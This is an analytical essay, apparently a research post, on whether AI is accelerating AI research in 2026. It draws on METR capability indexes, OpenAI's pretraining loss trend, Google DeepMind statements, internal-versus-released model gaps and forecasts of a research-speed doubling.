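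In its capability update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR tested public models on a larger set of tasks, including much longer ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that exponential progress continues where a computer can check the answer, but that models are weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

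Those failures matter because AI would have to design evaluations to automate AI research. They are consistent with METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". In late 2026, AI mostly speeds up the work of people, who still choose what to try. The feedback scenario's main prediction is about what happens once AI does most of the research, which it does not yet do.

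The update found no break in METR's capability index, the MCI. This mildly favours nostalgebraist's explanation, because a delayed boom at one company would not show in a trend that OpenAI had already changed in 2024. One would also expect no break if the acceleration began only recently, or mainly in models that no outsider has tested. A longer run of public scores could distinguish between these explanations, but abilities are, in the words of the update's title, "getting harder to measure".

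### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

If AI tools as good as Claude speed up AI research, other leading companies should benefit too. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

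This is the best evidence against a general acceleration. It also shows that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of research speed. But a month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains. The News International reported the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

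The two statements can both be true. AI may have become much more useful within weeks, or it may help a great deal while easy ideas run out, so that the index rises no faster. But the October finding should count for more until Google publishes newer figures, because it describes a measured trend and the other statement is a remark in an interview.

OpenAI's evidence is more dramatic. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, published the company's loss record on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He hopes that developers will use loss to agree on limits for future models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models' loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, leaving out an even better internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven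 times as fast.

GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, which is 0.143 lower than GPT-4o's. At the old rate, that fall would have taken six and a half years. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models give to the correct next piece of code rose from about 40 per cent with GPT-4o to about 47 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra.

However, a sevenfold acceleration in loss is not the same as a sevenfold acceleration in ability. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the AECI because it lacked reasoning training. 机器之心 reports that METR's range for the acceleration is 4 to 10 times, and notes that the ECI did not accelerate nearly as much.

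The old rate may also be misleadingly low. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems with a model known as Spud around March 2026, which is when METR's line bends. OpenAI's president had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A company that applies two years of accumulated ideas and then trains several larger models would produce this curve with ordinary human effort.

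The data are consistent with that explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to fall with GPT-5.3. If OpenAI neglected pretraining for most of that time, the figure of seven comes from comparing a good year with a bad baseline. Mowshowitz also notes that a change in how the models divide text into pieces may distort the oldest scores, and cites Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that the text sample is small.

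In a note of 5 December, METR suggested another reason why loss and the capability indexes disagree: models may differ in how well they use additional written output (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). If the newest models gain less from long reasoning than earlier ones did, their benchmark scores could partly hide improvements in pretraining. METR presents this only as a hypothesis, and it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its main research.

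OpenAI's record establishes that pretraining can still improve quickly, but it is weak evidence of feedback because a backlog of human ideas would produce the same bend. Results from a few more models would help distinguish the two explanations. A backlog should run out, slowing the fall in loss towards an ordinary rate, but the fall could stay fast if AI systems doing research kept producing improvements.

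### The gap between internal and released models

Outsiders usually date a model from its release, when the company may already have been using it for months. METR instead used the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees. The scores 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts show that the best internal model has moved further ahead of the released ones.

| Month in 2026 | Internal model, AECI | Model released that month, AECI | Gap at 29 points a year |
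|---|---|---|---|
| August | 175.8 | 174.6 (Fable 5.1) | 2 weeks |
| September | 181.8 | 177.4 (Opus 5.5) | 8 weeks |
| November | 186.3 | 179.4 (Fable 5.2) | 12 weeks |

A three-month delay in releasing a model hides more progress as the pace of progress rises. If Anthropic's pace doubled again, to 58 points a year, a model held back for three months would be about 15 points behind the company's best when it came out, which is roughly a year of progress at the rate before October 2025.

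The delay can also make a takeoff look more sudden. If a company released nothing for six months while each internal model helped to build the next, customers might mistake the feedback scenario for the large-jump scenario. The difference would matter little in practice to anyone outside the company, because they would be warned only after most of the change had happened.

Something similar has already happened on a small scale. Anthropic said in a public document in August that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models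 of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, almost four months later.

Smooth public benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence against a takeoff in progress than they would be if companies released every model immediately. They can rule out a large acceleration that began a year ago but provide very little evidence about one that began last month. OpenAI has the same kind of gap. Its unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732, well below GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, and Anthropic had no index score for it.

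### What a doubling counts against

Most forecasters expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3, so the top of Greenblatt's range is still plausible, but 1.15 looks too low unless one of the least favourable analyses is correct. The forecast in the documentation for Opus 5.5, written about six weeks before METR's assessment came out, was better, at 1.5 times or more.

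Cotra had also been too cautious. In January 2026 she expected the best time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 was already estimated at roughly 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast felt much too conservative. The estimate was uncertain, though, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

Christiano's 2021 forecast has held up best. He predicted that AI would double the speed of AI research several times, at shrinking intervals. The first doubling may have happened, gradually enough to be spread over a series of ordinary product releases, as he expected. Nobody has yet measured a second.

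AI now writes most of the code at leading companies, and measured progress there is one to three times as fast as before. This counts against any version of the feedback scenario in which partial automation is enough to set off an explosion. Suppose this result had a 10 per cent chance if an explosion follows within months of AI taking over the coding, and an 80 per cent chance if progress is gradual. The likelihood ratio would then be 8 to 1 in favour of gradual progress.

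The same evidence also counts against the claim that AI has no effect on the speed of AI research, but less heavily, because Anthropic's faster pace could have come from hiring and late reasoning training, and Google found no acceleration. A ratio of about 3 against "no effect" seems reasonable, since METR's staff saw the hidden data and most attributed the speed-up largely to AI. The ratio should be closer to 2 for someone who trusts only public evidence.

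A doubling is little evidence of what happens when AI can do the rest of the job. If AI does a share f of research work almost instantly and people do the remainder at their old speed, research labour becomes 1/(1 − f) times as fast.

| Share of research work that AI does | Labour speed-up | Software speed-up, if labour's share is one half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 | 1.4 |
| 75 per cent | 4 | 2 |
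| 90 per cent | 10 | 3.2 |
| 99 per cent | 100 | 10 |

Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last tenth of the work. If Cotra's estimate of a tenfold labour speed-up is right, Anthropic would be at the third row, and a little more automation would make a great difference. On the lowest estimate, it has not reached the second row. METR found that models are poor at judgement, which suggests that the last tenth will also be the hardest to automate, but this does not show how long automating it will take.

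The table also does not show that the faster pace would last. That depends on whether r stays above 1, and progress can speed up at first even if it later slows. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation, in which each speed-up brings the next one sooner, leads to superintelligence within a year. That is how fast events could move if nothing slowed them down, but one year of data from one company is not enough to tell whether something would.

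The next measurements may be harder to interpret. On 30 November, according to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If the index rises more slowly, the delay may be the cause, rather than a shortage of ideas.
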